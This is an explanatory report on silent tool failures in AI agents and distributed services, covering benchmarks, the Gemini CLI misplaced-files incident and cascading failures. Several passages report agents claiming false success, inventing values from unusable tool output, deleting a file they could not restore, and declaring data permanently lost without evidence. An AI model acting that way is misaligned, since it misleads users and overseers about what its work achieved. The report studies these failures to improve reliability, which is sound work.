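# Silent failures in agentic systems: when a tool reports success and the intended effect is missing

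## What a silent failure is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool (a file system, a database, a web service), reads the reply, and repeats this until it judges the task done. A silent failure is a tool call whose reply looks successful although the intended effect, or the data the agent needed, is missing, partial or wrong. In a signalled failure, which some authors call "loud", the agent gets an error message, an error status or a timeout. The difference matters because an agent decides its next step by reading the last reply.

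### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking. The model receives the request, some instructions, and a list of tools with their parameters, all as text. The text it produces includes a structured call, such as a cancellation with a booking number. A surrounding program, not the model, extracts the call, executes it, and adds the reply to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing more. The model then runs again on the longer context and produces either another call or a final answer.

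Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark for e-commerce agents, write this loop as three equations. With q for the user's query, hₜ for the history at step t and T for the set of tools:

aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The agent A picks an action aₜ, the environment E executes it and returns an observation oₜ, and the pair is appended to the history. The third equation, which updates the history, includes oₜ but has no term for what the action did. A wrong observation is therefore recorded in the same way as a correct one, and every later choice depends on it.

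An agent can independently check the state of the world after an action, for example by listing a directory after writing a file or querying a booking after cancelling it. This is called a postcondition check. It requires another tool call and reply, and an agent that has just received the reply "cancelled" has no particular reason to make that call. Sometimes the context holds other evidence of the failure, such as an earlier reply that contradicts the new one or a sum the model could work out itself. This evidence may help less than expected. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) recounts an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which language models often accepted wrong results from a deliberately faulty calculator.

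### Reply and effect

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a notation that keeps the reply apart from the effect. They describe a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r the reply, S the state of the world before the call and S′ the state after it. The reply reaches the agent through what they call the response channel, while the action changes the world through the effect channel. They define a tool as atomic if and only if

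r ≡ (S → S′),

that is, when the reply faithfully encodes the change from S to S′.

"Faithful" fits a call that satisfies the equation better than "atomic" does. Database engineers call a transaction atomic when it either commits completely or changes nothing, but a tool that applied half of a change and reported exactly that half would also satisfy the equation. A faithful call can still fail. If the booking number does not exist, the reply "no such booking" is faithful, and S′ equals S.

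To tell whether a call has failed, one also needs to know what it was for. Mansoor and colleagues express the purpose as a postcondition C(S′), a test that equals 1 if the world after the call shows all the expected effects and 0 if it does not. For an invoice, the test might require that a row exists, that it carries the right invoice number and that it shows the right amount. Crossing this test with the reply gives four cases:

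| | Effect present: C(S′) = 1 | Effect missing or partial: C(S′) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply looks successful | Ordinary success | Silent failure |
| Reply shows an error or a timeout | Action worked, reply reads as failure | Signalled failure |

A read should change nothing, so S′ equals S. The reply is faithful when it gives the part of S that the agent asked for, complete and up to date.

The simplest silent failure is a write that a tool acknowledges but never applies. For example, a cancellation service queues a request and replies "cancelled", but the program that processes the queue crashes, so the booking is never cancelled. A tool can also apply only part of a write. A service might create an invoice record and return HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success, without ever setting the record's status to "recorded". A check that only confirms the record exists will pass.

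A read can fail silently by returning wrong, stale or incomplete data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After a software update, the profile tool changes its label for this user's interest from "local sports" to "blockchain". The new label is valid, and nothing in the reply suggests a fault. A read returns stale data when a database keeps several copies of its data and the read reaches a copy that has not yet received the latest write. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) describes an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records".

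A tool can also report success but return no usable content. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent is asked for an account balance and receives a tool reply with the status "ok" and the characters #Zx!! where the balance should be. Another reply in the paper has the status "ok", a null value, and a message that the query ran and returned no rows. This reply is harder to classify because "no rows" is correct if the account does not exist, and the agent may not be able to tell from the reply alone whether it does.

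Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Any reader can see that #Zx!! is not a balance, but last week's balance looks just like today's. Zhang and colleagues use "silent error" only for plausible values in the expected format, which would exclude #Zx!!. They also left stale values out of their benchmark, reasoning that an agent could recognise one only with earlier or dated evidence that it did not have.

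The remaining cell of the table is the reverse of a silent failure, where the tool returns an error even though the action took effect. For example, a payment goes through, but the confirmation gets lost on the network and the agent sees a timeout. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice, so Mansoor and colleagues built a retry wrapper that reads the state of the world first. In their notation, both cases have the same defect, an r that does not match S → S′. They differ for the agent because only the error gives it a reason to check the state of the world.

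### What authors mean by the term

Research on dependable computing already has words for most of this. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out the field's main definitions, and a set of slides by Laprie sorts failures by detectability into signalled and unsignalled ones. In that scheme a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service. The failure of one system then becomes a fault for the next. (Readers who go to that literature should know that a "fail-silent" system is one that either gives correct service or gives none. Silence there is the safe outcome, nearly the opposite of the meaning here.)

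The chain helps because recent authors use the word "silent" for different links in it. In one run from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a truncated read returned half of the rows that the agent needed. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, but the correct total was 48,750. Zhang and colleagues would call the tool's reply silent, and Kraishan's "quiet failures" and Sethi and colleagues' "unsignalled" ones occur at the same link. Kaynar and colleagues mostly use "silent" for the later event, the confident wrong total. They call the step in between "silent ingestion", when the agent accepts the faulty data on first contact without retrying or flagging it.

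Singh and colleagues define a silent failure as a property of the whole interaction. The call must appear successful, the returned information must be insufficient for the task, and no one may have adequately disclosed the limitation to the user or downstream agent. This definition suits an audit, where the concern is what finally reaches the scientist. But it makes the classification of a tool's reply depend on what the agent says later, so a truncated reply no longer counts as a silent failure if the agent adds "these are only the first 1,000".

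Some definitions don't require a misleading tool. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had models write code for mechanical parts. They count a silent failure when the part is a valid solid, the agent claims to have finished, and at least one measured requirement fails, for instance because a ring of bolt holes has the wrong diameter. In one condition, the models wrote the code in a single pass without feedback, and 22 of 156 attempts still failed silently. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, also says that agents "fail silently" when they claim a completion that the environment contradicts.

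The term is also used even more broadly, for any failure that sets off no alarm. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure as a code patch that passes the available tests but keeps or introduces a security hole, and reports 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 runs. One patch was supposed to stop attackers from injecting commands through outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place, and the patch passed the tests, which used only harmless inputs. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes agents that drift to irrelevant tools, agents that get caught in loops, and answers that leave out what the user asked for. Its labels are broader than its definition because they also count a run as anomalous if its log records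 an error status, so some of the "silent" failures in its data did produce an error signal.

A rate of silent failure therefore means little unless the reader knows which link was counted, and out of what total. From here on, the term covers only tool replies that look successful when the effect or data are missing, partial or wrong, as in the table. Separate terms cover what the agent then asserts. Fabrication means stating as fact a value that the tools did not supply or that rests on faulty data, like the 32,000 dollars. False success means claiming that a task is done when the environment shows that it is not. An honest failure is one where the agent says it could not get the data or finish the task.

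### Misled, misreporting or deceiving

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, observe that after a required tool fails, an agent can fail too by reporting success without evidence. Their benchmark sets the failed tool result in advance so that it tests only the agent's report. Misleading tool results and false agent reports can occur separately. An agent may read a plain error message and still claim success. Or it may receive a truncated table, notice that the row count is suspiciously round, and tell the user that the data are probably incomplete.

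The agent that added up half the rows falls between these cases. Its answer is false and counts as a fabrication under the definition above, but it correctly reported what its evidence appeared to show. An agent that receives #Zx!! and says the balance is $4,182.30 is giving a number with no basis in what it received. Both answers mislead the user equally, but the first agent needed better evidence, while the second already had enough to know that it had no answer.

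Neither case amounts to deliberate deception, which would require an agent to represent the true state of affairs in some form and assert something else in order to mislead. Sethi and colleagues call two kinds of answer "dishonest": one that presents a value without warning when the tool's reply held nothing usable, and one that declines but invents the reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances when the tool exists to provide it. They assign these labels by comparing the answer with the reply and the tool's declared function, without judging intent. If a model's written reasoning noted the failure and its answer denied it, that would be stronger evidence of deception, but not proof, because studies that Kraishan reviews found that such reasoning does not always name what influenced the answer. Similarly, an agent's "belief state" here means only what its words and next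 tool calls presuppose about the world.

### Harder in what sense?

Comparing how well agents handle silent and signalled failures means checking separately whether the agent notices the failure, traces it to its cause, repairs the damage and reports honestly what happened. Kraishan points out that research on how people supervise automation has long studied the failure to notice a malfunction separately from the failure to respond to it, and that tests of agents rarely do so. A run that misses its goal gets the same score whether the agent never saw the problem or saw it and couldn't find a way round it, even though the two need different fixes.

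To measure noticing, Kraishan had a second model read one tool call, the tool's reply and the agent's next words, and decide whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. The second model did not know whether a fault had occurred. It also scored runs without any fault, because an agent that complains about every reply would otherwise be counted as noticing every failure. Zhang and colleagues count a failure as noticed only if the agent explicitly identifies the anomaly and takes some related remedial action. For tracing, they check whether the agent goes back to the tool that produced the bad value. An agent that suspects the wrong tool will repeat calls that were already correct and keep the false value.

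Repair can happen without either. Kraishan counts a task as recovered when the environment ends in the same state as in the same model's fault-free run. In that experiment, a corrupted reply doesn't change the underlying state, so an agent that never notices the corruption can still reach the correct end state if it doesn't need the corrupted value.

*RITE* gives the best evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without another. Ten models each continued the same recorded workflows from the same point, with the last value correct, silently wrong or openly missing. Silent errors cut task success to roughly half its level with correct values, and the models did worse on them than on open failures. Models often failed to suspect the wrong value, some that suspected it did not fetch it again, and some that fetched it again did not carry the correction through to the answer. When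 Zhang and colleagues added a light checking step, the models noticed errors and refetched values more often, but their task success improved only a little.

Honest reporting matters most when a failure can't be repaired, and in those cases a signalled failure can be as hard as a silent one. An agent that reads "permission denied" already knows that the call failed, but if there is no other way to reach the file, it cannot complete the task and the most it can do is tell the user so.

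## The Gemini CLI incident of July 2025: files moved to a directory that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the command line, to reorganise a folder on his Windows computer. The agent issued commands to create a new directory and move his files there, then reported success. Gupta could find neither the directory nor the files. He concluded that the agent had destroyed them, and news sites repeated this, but he later found the files in the root of his C: drive, where the agent had mistakenly put them.

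Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and describes himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer, according to a Mashable report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He posted the session as issue 4586 on the Gemini CLI repository and wrote about it on his own site. Programmers on the forum Hacker News then criticized the write-up, and frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, carries their discussion. In the last comment there, a user called suttontom quotes Gupta's later reply on the issue, which reports that the files were recovered. This evidence is second-hand, but there is little reason to doubt it, because suttontom quotes the reply at length and links to it, and Gupta was withdrawing his own claim.

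### The session, command by command

Gupta had made a test folder for experiments with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He ran Gemini CLI inside that folder and asked it to rename the folder and move the files to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in and would try a different approach. It then issued mkdir, the command that creates a directory, with the path `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots stand for the parent folder, so the new directory should have appeared next to the old one, on the desktop.

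| Command sent | What the tool returned | What the agent then believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the current folder | Something the agent read as a refusal | An agent can't rename the folder it is running in | Probably the same |
| `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | Apparently no error | The new directory is on the desktop | The desktop had no such directory; there was probably one elsewhere |
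| `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | A reply the agent took for success | Everything is in the new directory | The loose files had left the old folder, but the subfolders had not, and nothing had reached the desktop |
| List the old folder | Subfolders but no files | The files have arrived and only the subfolders remain | The files had gone somewhere else |
| Move the subfolders separately | Replies the agent took for success | The task is done | The old folder was empty and the desktop had no new one |
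| Move everything back, at Gupta's request | Failures | The data are lost for good | The files were in the root of C: |

The tool's replies are the least certain part of this reconstruction. Commenters in the frontpage thread quote the commands and the agent's words, but they infer most of the replies from these.

Gupta discovered the problem before the agent did. According to LatestLY, a news site, he looked on the desktop and in the file manager, double-checked the path, and then opened the old folder, which was also empty. The agent interpreted its results as progress until he asked for the files back, when it ran into a contradiction that it couldn't interpret that way.

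### Did the moves overwrite the files?

Gupta proposed in his write-up that mkdir had failed and that the move commands had then destroyed the files one by one. He explained that when the destination of a move doesn't exist, Windows treats it as a new name for the file. Suppose the folder holds a.txt, b.txt and c.txt. The first move renames a.txt to "anuraag_xyz project". The second gives b.txt the same name and overwrites the first file, and the third does the same with c.txt. One file remains, with the contents of c.txt and no extension.

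Gupta is right that moving a single file to a missing destination renames it, as commenters in the frontpage thread confirmed for both Windows and Linux. He cited Microsoft's documentation of the move command, but three commenters who read the page found no description of this behaviour. He also wrote that the renamed file would end up in the current folder, but the path began with two dots, which would put the file in the parent folder. His theory therefore predicts one surviving file on the desktop. A commenter called clippyplz pointed out that the session's output showed no such file there.

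The wildcard is a further problem for the theory that the files overwrote one another. The agent sent one command with an asterisk, which stands for all the files in the folder, rather than a separate move for each file. Two commenters, layer8 and Ukv, wrote that Windows refuses such a command when the destination is missing and prints "Cannot move multiple files to a single file." A third, llm_nerd, claimed that Windows creates the missing directory and moves the files into it. These accounts conflict, but the files would not have overwritten one another under either. According to layer8, `move` also asks for confirmation before it overwrites anything, except when a batch file invokes it, which is how the agent may have been running its commands.

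The files were later found in another folder, so they had not been overwritten. Gupta had warned readers that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had produced the technical analysis with the help of AI. In his later reply, he partly blamed the false alarm on Gemini CLI's responses and on the analysis that Gemini and Claude had given him afterwards.

By then the theory had spread. A WinBuzzer report held by the AI Incident Database presents the sequence of overwrites as fact. The database's *Incident 1178* describes the files as permanently deleted, though it attributes this claim to Gupta. The Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* says that Gemini CLI "destroyed user files" and pairs the case with one in which Replit's coding service deleted a production database. Anyone using these records to count destructive agent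 incidents would wrongly include this one.

None of the accounts describes a fix for the misplaced files. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that Google issued urgent patches but does not indicate that any of them addressed this problem. The entry's summary, labelled "AI generated", combines Gupta's case with a separate security flaw that let attackers run commands and extract data unnoticed. Google later announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving individual users on June 18, 2026, and directed them to a successor, Antigravity CLI.

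### A missed error, or no error at all

Gupta and the agent both blamed mkdir. The agent said the command had "likely failed silently", which would mean that no error reached the agent. Gupta thought mkdir had almost certainly failed and that the variety of error codes it can return might have confused the agent. In that case, mkdir reported the failure and the agent missed it. A commenter in the frontpage thread objected that programs don't normally need to tell these codes apart, because zero means success and anything else means failure. Another commenter, gpm, had used coding agents whose surrounding software didn't report to the model whether a terminal command had failed, so an error can also be lost before it reaches the model.

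Ukv suggested that mkdir had created the directory, but that the two dots led somewhere other than the desktop, perhaps because the tool ran its commands from a link to the project folder stored elsewhere on the disk. This fits the evidence better, because the loose files did leave the old folder. If layer8 and Ukv are right about the wildcard, that could only happen if Windows found a real directory at the destination. If llm_nerd is right, the move could have created the directory, and the result of mkdir hardly matters. Another commenter, daxfohl, reasoned that the files had to be somewhere and guessed the root folder, apparently without having seen Gupta's correction.

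Nobody in the thread shows why the two dots would lead to the root of C:, and Gupta's reply, as suttontom quotes it, doesn't give the full path. Also, if the path consistently led to the wrong place, moving the files back along the same path should have worked, but it didn't. This may be because, as llm_nerd remarked, the agent seemed to lose track of where it had put the directory and began looking for it inside the current folder.

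Gupta's account establishes the empty desktop, the empty folder and the later recovery. He inferred that mkdir failed, and he was probably wrong. It is unclear whether there was ever an error message. If Ukv is right, mkdir's reply was accurate because it had created a directory. The call still counts as a silent failure, since the intended effect was a directory on the desktop, but better error reporting would not have prevented it.

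### Where one listing would have helped

Gemini CLI could first have detected the missing directory right after running mkdir, before it moved any files. Listing the desktop then would have shown no "anuraag_xyz project" directory, whichever explanation is correct.

Listing the directory by the relative path the agent had just given to mkdir, `..\anuraag_xyz project`, would not have been a reliable check. If mkdir had failed, Windows would have returned a path-not-found error. But if mkdir had created the directory in the wrong place, the same relative path would have led there, and the agent would have seen an empty new directory, as it expected. The Windows listing command prints the folder's full path above its contents, but the agent would have had to compare that path with the intended location. Using the full path of the desktop from the start avoids this problem.

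After the first move, the agent listed the contents of the old folder but not the destination. It found subfolders but no files, because the wildcard in the Windows move command matches only files. It treated the subfolders as unfinished work, so it continued and moved them separately. A listing of the source folder can't show whether a move succeeded, because the files disappear from it whether they reach the right place, reach the wrong one or are destroyed.

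The agent may also have had difficulty checking the destination with the tools it had. It repeatedly said that it could see only files inside the project directory, and at the end it gave this as the reason it couldn't search further. But its shell commands could move files out of that directory, and an agent that can write to places it cannot read can't confirm what it did there. One commenter, pmxi, thought Gupta had caused the problem by asking for changes outside the folder that such tools are meant to stay in. Keeping requests inside that folder is reasonable advice for users, but the tool could have refused the command.

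### What late discovery costs

The agent carried out each step correctly given what it believed, but each step made the repair larger. If it had checked the desktop right after mkdir, it would have needed only one more command to create the directory in the right place. After the first move, someone had to find the loose files. After the remaining moves, the subfolders were missing too, and nothing in the old folder showed where anything had gone.

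Gupta's files were intact the whole time and could still have been recovered, because moving a file within one drive changes its location but not its contents. The agent couldn't restore them because it didn't know where they were. Under the overwriting theory, the first move would have destroyed nothing, but each later move would have destroyed one file, and a check at the end would have found only one left. The harm from noticing late therefore depends on what the agent does in the meantime, particularly whether it destroys the only copy of something.

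Other users in the frontpage thread describe coding agents that deleted files and then needed to recover them. GitHub Copilot garbled a file while editing it for the user gs17. It announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, deleted it, and then no longer had enough of the original in its context to recreate it. The garbled file might have been repairable. In a session that gpm describes, Claude deleted a program's main source file by mistake, noticed, and restored it with an undo command. The command was technically the wrong one, but a recent version was available because gpm had instructed the agent to save one after every terminal command. These anecdotes don't show how often such things happen, but they do show that a saved copy can matter more than the agent's skill at recovery.

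The agent's last message also misled Gupta. The agent correctly told him that it had sent his files "to an unknown location" and could not find them. It then said that it had lost his data and that the failure was irreversible, though its only evidence was a search that stopped at the edge of the project folder. The message honestly admitted that the task had gone wrong, but it replaced the false belief that the files were safe with another, that they were gone. Gupta accepted this and published an account of a deletion. A more useful message would have told him that the files had left the folder for a place the agent couldn't see, and that he should search the whole drive for one of them by name.

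## Cascading failures between services, and how their errors travel back to the caller

Gemini CLI kept moving files because nothing in the replies gave it a clear reason to stop. Among the services behind a large website, a failed call usually does give the caller such a reason, and engineers have written a lot of software to respond to it. Pathak and colleagues describe errors between microservices, the small programs that make up such a website, as typically explicit and predictable, while agents often fail silently. This describes many failures between services well, but it leaves out the damage that explicit errors can do and a large group of silent failures that engineers of distributed systems have studied for years.

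### An error on its way back

Suppose a customer orders a bicycle from an online shop. The website's front end, A, calls an order service, B. B calls a stock service, C, which asks a database, D, to reserve the bicycle. Errors travel back along the same path. If D can't write the reservation, it returns an error code to C, C can return one to B, and B can return one to A. Exceptions inside a single program behave similarly, passing from a function to its caller until some code handles them.

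C can detect a failure even if D isn't running, because C can set a deadline for the reply and time out when it passes. The caller therefore still gets an error when a machine crashes or a cable is cut. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping large services running, recommends one deadline for the whole chain. If A allows 30 seconds and uses 7 before it calls B, then B has 23 seconds, and if B uses 4, C has 19. Without a shared deadline, C and D may keep working on an order that A has already abandoned.

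Each caller that receives the error still has the request and can try to handle the failure. C can retry, provided that a second attempt can't reserve a second bicycle. Retrying is often enough if the network only dropped a packet. B can fall back on a worse but usable result, such as accepting the order "subject to availability". In Google's chapter, an overloaded search service falls back to searching only the data it keeps in memory.

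C can also stop calling D for a while by using a circuit breaker, which counts failures and, once they pass a threshold, immediately blocks further calls so that D can recover. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives a failure rate of 10% as an example threshold. A milder response, called backpressure, is for C to slow down when D returns a status that means "overloaded", and for B and A to slow down in turn. A monitoring program can also count the errors and alert a person, and A can show the customer a message that the order did not go through.

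The right response depends on the kind of error. A malformed request will fail no matter how many times C sends it, so Google advises engineers to separate retryable errors from permanent ones and to give overload its own status.

### When the signal does the damage

Suppose D is overloaded, its errors don't indicate the overload, and A, B and C each make up to three attempts. C calls D three times, all three calls fail, and C returns an error to B. B calls C twice more, and C makes three calls each time, so D has now received nine requests. A then calls B twice more, which brings the total to 27 requests for one bicycle. In general, n layers of callers with k attempts each can produce kⁿ requests at the bottom. Google's example has three layers with four attempts each, which makes 64 requests.

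Google defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback, which retries can cause. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests per second but receives 10,100, so it rejects 100. Clients retry those 100 a second later, on top of the usual traffic, so the server receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, and the excess keeps growing. If the server crashes, its traffic moves to the remaining servers, which become more likely to crash too.

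By then, reducing traffic to its old level may not help, because some servers are down and the others may be using much of their capacity on requests that will fail anyway. In another of Google's examples, a service that normally handles 10,000 requests per second has only a tenth of its servers healthy, so traffic would have to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service could recover.

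*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a general account of outages that outlast their triggers. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) quotes the paper's view that the loop is the root cause, since many different triggers can lead to the same state, and he considers this uncontroversial. Engineers who fix only the bug that set off an outage therefore leave the system open to the next trigger.

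Huang, Magnusson and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports for *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) to see how common such outages were. Their survey lists 21 cases, though the abstract counts 22. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were of this kind. The reports often lacked detail, so some of the classifications rest on judgement, and the sample contains only incidents severe enough for a company to publish an account. Still, these failures took hours to repair even though customers could hardly miss them and the systems were full of error messages. Google's chapter adds that during an emergency it may not be obvious that retries are responsible, because a rising retry rate looks like a symptom.

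*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the mechanism in a small simulation. A server could handle 35 requests per time step, and clients sent 30 new ones, retrying any request that wasn't acknowledged within four steps. The system recovered from a short surge. After a longer one, the backlog kept growing even though clients were again sending only 30 new requests per step, because the server was using its capacity to acknowledge retries of requests it had already served. Retrying unacknowledged requests and answering every incoming request were each reasonable on their own.

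In this model, waiting exponentially longer between retries ended the failure. Serving original requests before retries also ended it, without the extra delay. Limiting the number of retries was not enough by itself. Google recommends retrying at only one layer, randomising the delays so that clients don't all return at once, and giving each process a retry budget, for example 60 per minute, after which requests simply fail. According to the IEEE Computer Society article, circuit breakers make a system harder to test because they switch it between two modes of behaviour, and they can prolong recovery by cutting off all traffic to a service that could still handle some of it.

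Errors are still desirable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes timeouts and retries as ordinary ways for engineers to make services resilient to common failures. The danger arises when callers all respond to the same error in the same way, regardless of what it means.

### The same chain with a false success

Now suppose that D returns success and reserves nothing.

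| | D returns an error | D returns success and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| C, the stock service | Retries, then returns an error to B | Returns "reserved" to B |
| B, the order service | Stops before charging the card | Charges the card and sends the order to the warehouse |
| A, the front end | Shows an error message | Shows a confirmation |
| Monitoring | Counts a failure at D | Counts another success at D |
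| The next day | The customer knows there is no order | A warehouse worker looks for a bicycle that another customer has bought |

A, B and C work correctly in both columns. But in the right-hand column, the false result passes from the reservation to the payment to the warehouse, and no error travels back.

After a false success, the shop can't easily tell when the failure happened. An error would have reached C within its deadline, usually in seconds. The log also records the time of the false success, but that entry looks like every other entry, and the first unusual event is the worker's search a day later. An engineer investigating the failure has to consider everything that happened in between.

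The shop also doesn't learn where the failure occurred. An error code from D, passed back through C, would have pointed to D. Instead, the complaint comes from the warehouse, which was not part of the chain, and the logs of all four services show success.

Finally, nothing triggers a recovery. Retries, fallbacks, circuit breakers and alerts run when a call fails, so they don't run here, however well they are written. It would have been better if D had been down, because C's timeout would have fired, whereas the success reply cancelled it. By the time the worker finds the mistake, a retry can no longer fix it, and the shop has to refund a payment and apologise.

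Writers on agents sometimes call this forward movement a "cascading failure" too. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, uses the term in its list for agentic applications. There it means an error, such as an invented fact or a corrupted memory, that passes from one agent to the next without anyone stopping it. Google's sense is nearly the opposite. In an overloaded chain, trouble at D spreads back to its callers and across to other servers, with plenty of error messages, and it grows because each failure makes the next more likely. A false reservation can end up in ten reports without making another one more likely. The two problems also need different remedies, because a circuit breaker that counts errors does nothing against a false record that arrives with a success code. This section uses "cascading failure" in Google's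 older sense.

### Services fail silently too

The right-hand column could equally describe an agent and its tools, but nothing in it requires a language model. Engineers have documented several kinds of failure between ordinary services where some or all of the signal is missing.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as a state in which at least one application observes that a system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy. In one case from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, a fault such as a driver bug cut virtual machines off from the network. The monitor still received regular "heartbeat" messages from those machines by a local route that didn't use the broken network connection, so it treated them as healthy. No recovery began until a customer complained.

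In a gray failure, some components detect the problem and others miss it. In the bicycle chain, C would get timeouts while D passed every health check. Only the health check would be a silent failure in the sense used here. The timeouts would still let C retry or report an error, even if nobody repaired D.

Redundancy, the usual protection against failure, can also work badly when the monitor receives no signal. A data centre's network normally routes traffic around a switch that has crashed, but it doesn't usually do so for a switch that randomly drops packets. Huang, Guo and colleagues consider a request that fans out to m servers through a network with n core switches. The probability that it passes through one particular switch is

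1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ.

With 10 switches and 50 servers this is about 99.5%, so one bad switch can delay almost every request. Adding switches increases the chance that at least one of them is bad.

A gray failure can also turn into a cascading one. In an Azure storage system, a bug hid that a server was almost out of space, and the storage manager kept sending it data until it crashed. The server rebooted, looked healthy, received more data and crashed again. After several rounds, another part of the system detected the reboots and took the server out of service. This left less space overall, so other servers filled up, crashed repeatedly and were taken out of service too. The manager had received a signal each time the server crashed, but it responded by rebooting the server, which did not fix the full disk.

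Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied failures closer to the false reservation. A silent semantic violation occurs when a system breaks one of its guarantees but keeps running without an error, a crash or a timeout. One of their cases involves Kafka, which stores and passes on streams of messages. When Kafka acknowledges a message, it guarantees that at least a configured number of copies exist. In this case, the server in charge of a set of messages lost that role and regained it, and some messages disappeared even though the sender had received replies with no error. Lou and colleagues call this a "false success", which in this report's terms is a silent failure of a write.

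They sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems and identified 747 as potential failures in real use. Of these, 268 (36%) were silent semantic violations. Their headline figure of 39% is the average of the nine systems' rates, which ranged from 20% to 57%. They then examined 109 cases in detail.

These numbers show that silent failures also happen outside agentic systems, but not that a third of all failures between services are silent. The sample counts bug reports rather than individual failures. A network can drop thousands of packets a day without anyone filing a report if retries deal with all of them. Most individual failures between services may well be explicit, as Pathak and colleagues claim. The sample also misses every silent failure that nobody has noticed.

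In 34 of the cases, the reports clearly described how the user noticed the failure, and every time the user had come across something odd elsewhere. About a third noticed errors in other requests, and the rest noticed strange log entries, unexpected files or slow performance. In a case involving ZooKeeper, a service in which programs register so that others can find them, the entry for a crashed program remained in the register, so other programs kept trying to connect to it. Any connection errors they received would have pointed to the crashed program, although the fault lay in ZooKeeper.

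Even a processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing data to one core of one processor. The core computed 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, though it computed the power of 52 correctly. Software that used such results to calculate file sizes treated some files as empty and left them out. Google engineers described similar cores in *Cores that don't count* the same year and estimated that they found a few per several thousand machines.

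The useful contrast is therefore between signalled and silent failures, whether the caller is a stock service or a language model.

### Checking at the ends

Saltzer, Reed and Clark's classic paper *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) argues that some functions, including reliable delivery, can be complete and correct only with the help of the application at the ends of a connection. Checks along the way may save time, but they can't replace a check at the end. In an example from a network at MIT, each link checked the data that crossed it, but one of the machines joining the links occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data within its memory, between one link's check and the next. Every link still reported a correct transfer, and an operating system's source code arrived with errors. The programmers had to compare files by hand with old printouts.

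Before charging the card, the bicycle shop's order service could check that the database contains a reservation for the order. This postcondition check would catch D's false success even if every reply in the chain had been "reserved".

Such a check can still miss an error if it shares the fault that caused it. One of Google's faulty cores made an error in encryption and the matching error in decryption. Data it encrypted came back intact when decrypted on the same core, but came out as gibberish on any other machine. A test on that core would therefore have passed. Similarly, Gemini CLI might have wrongly confirmed its own work if it had listed a directory using a wrong relative path.

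A check can also come too early. In 40% of the cases that Lou and colleagues studied, the system kept its guarantee at first but broke it later. For example, HDFS, a distributed file system, correctly put the copies of a block in different racks, but after some machines failed, all the copies were in one rack. An inspection right after the write would have found nothing wrong. Lou and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for guarantees that must hold over time.

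Someone also has to write down what should be true in a form that a program can test. Most of the broken guarantees were documented, but in prose. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) turned conditions from developers' existing test suites into checks on the running system. The checks detected 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers had reproduced, slowed the systems by 4% on average, and had a false-alarm rate between 1% and 3%.

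The database MongoDB keeps many of its internal checks active in the version that customers run, and the program crashes when one fails. It had the lowest share of silent violations among the nine systems, at 20%, though one system isn't enough to show that the checks are the reason. Some users complained of crashes after an upgrade, but the developers kept the checks on and preferred to fix the bugs behind the crashes.

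## The valve light at Three Mile Island, and why a false belief persists

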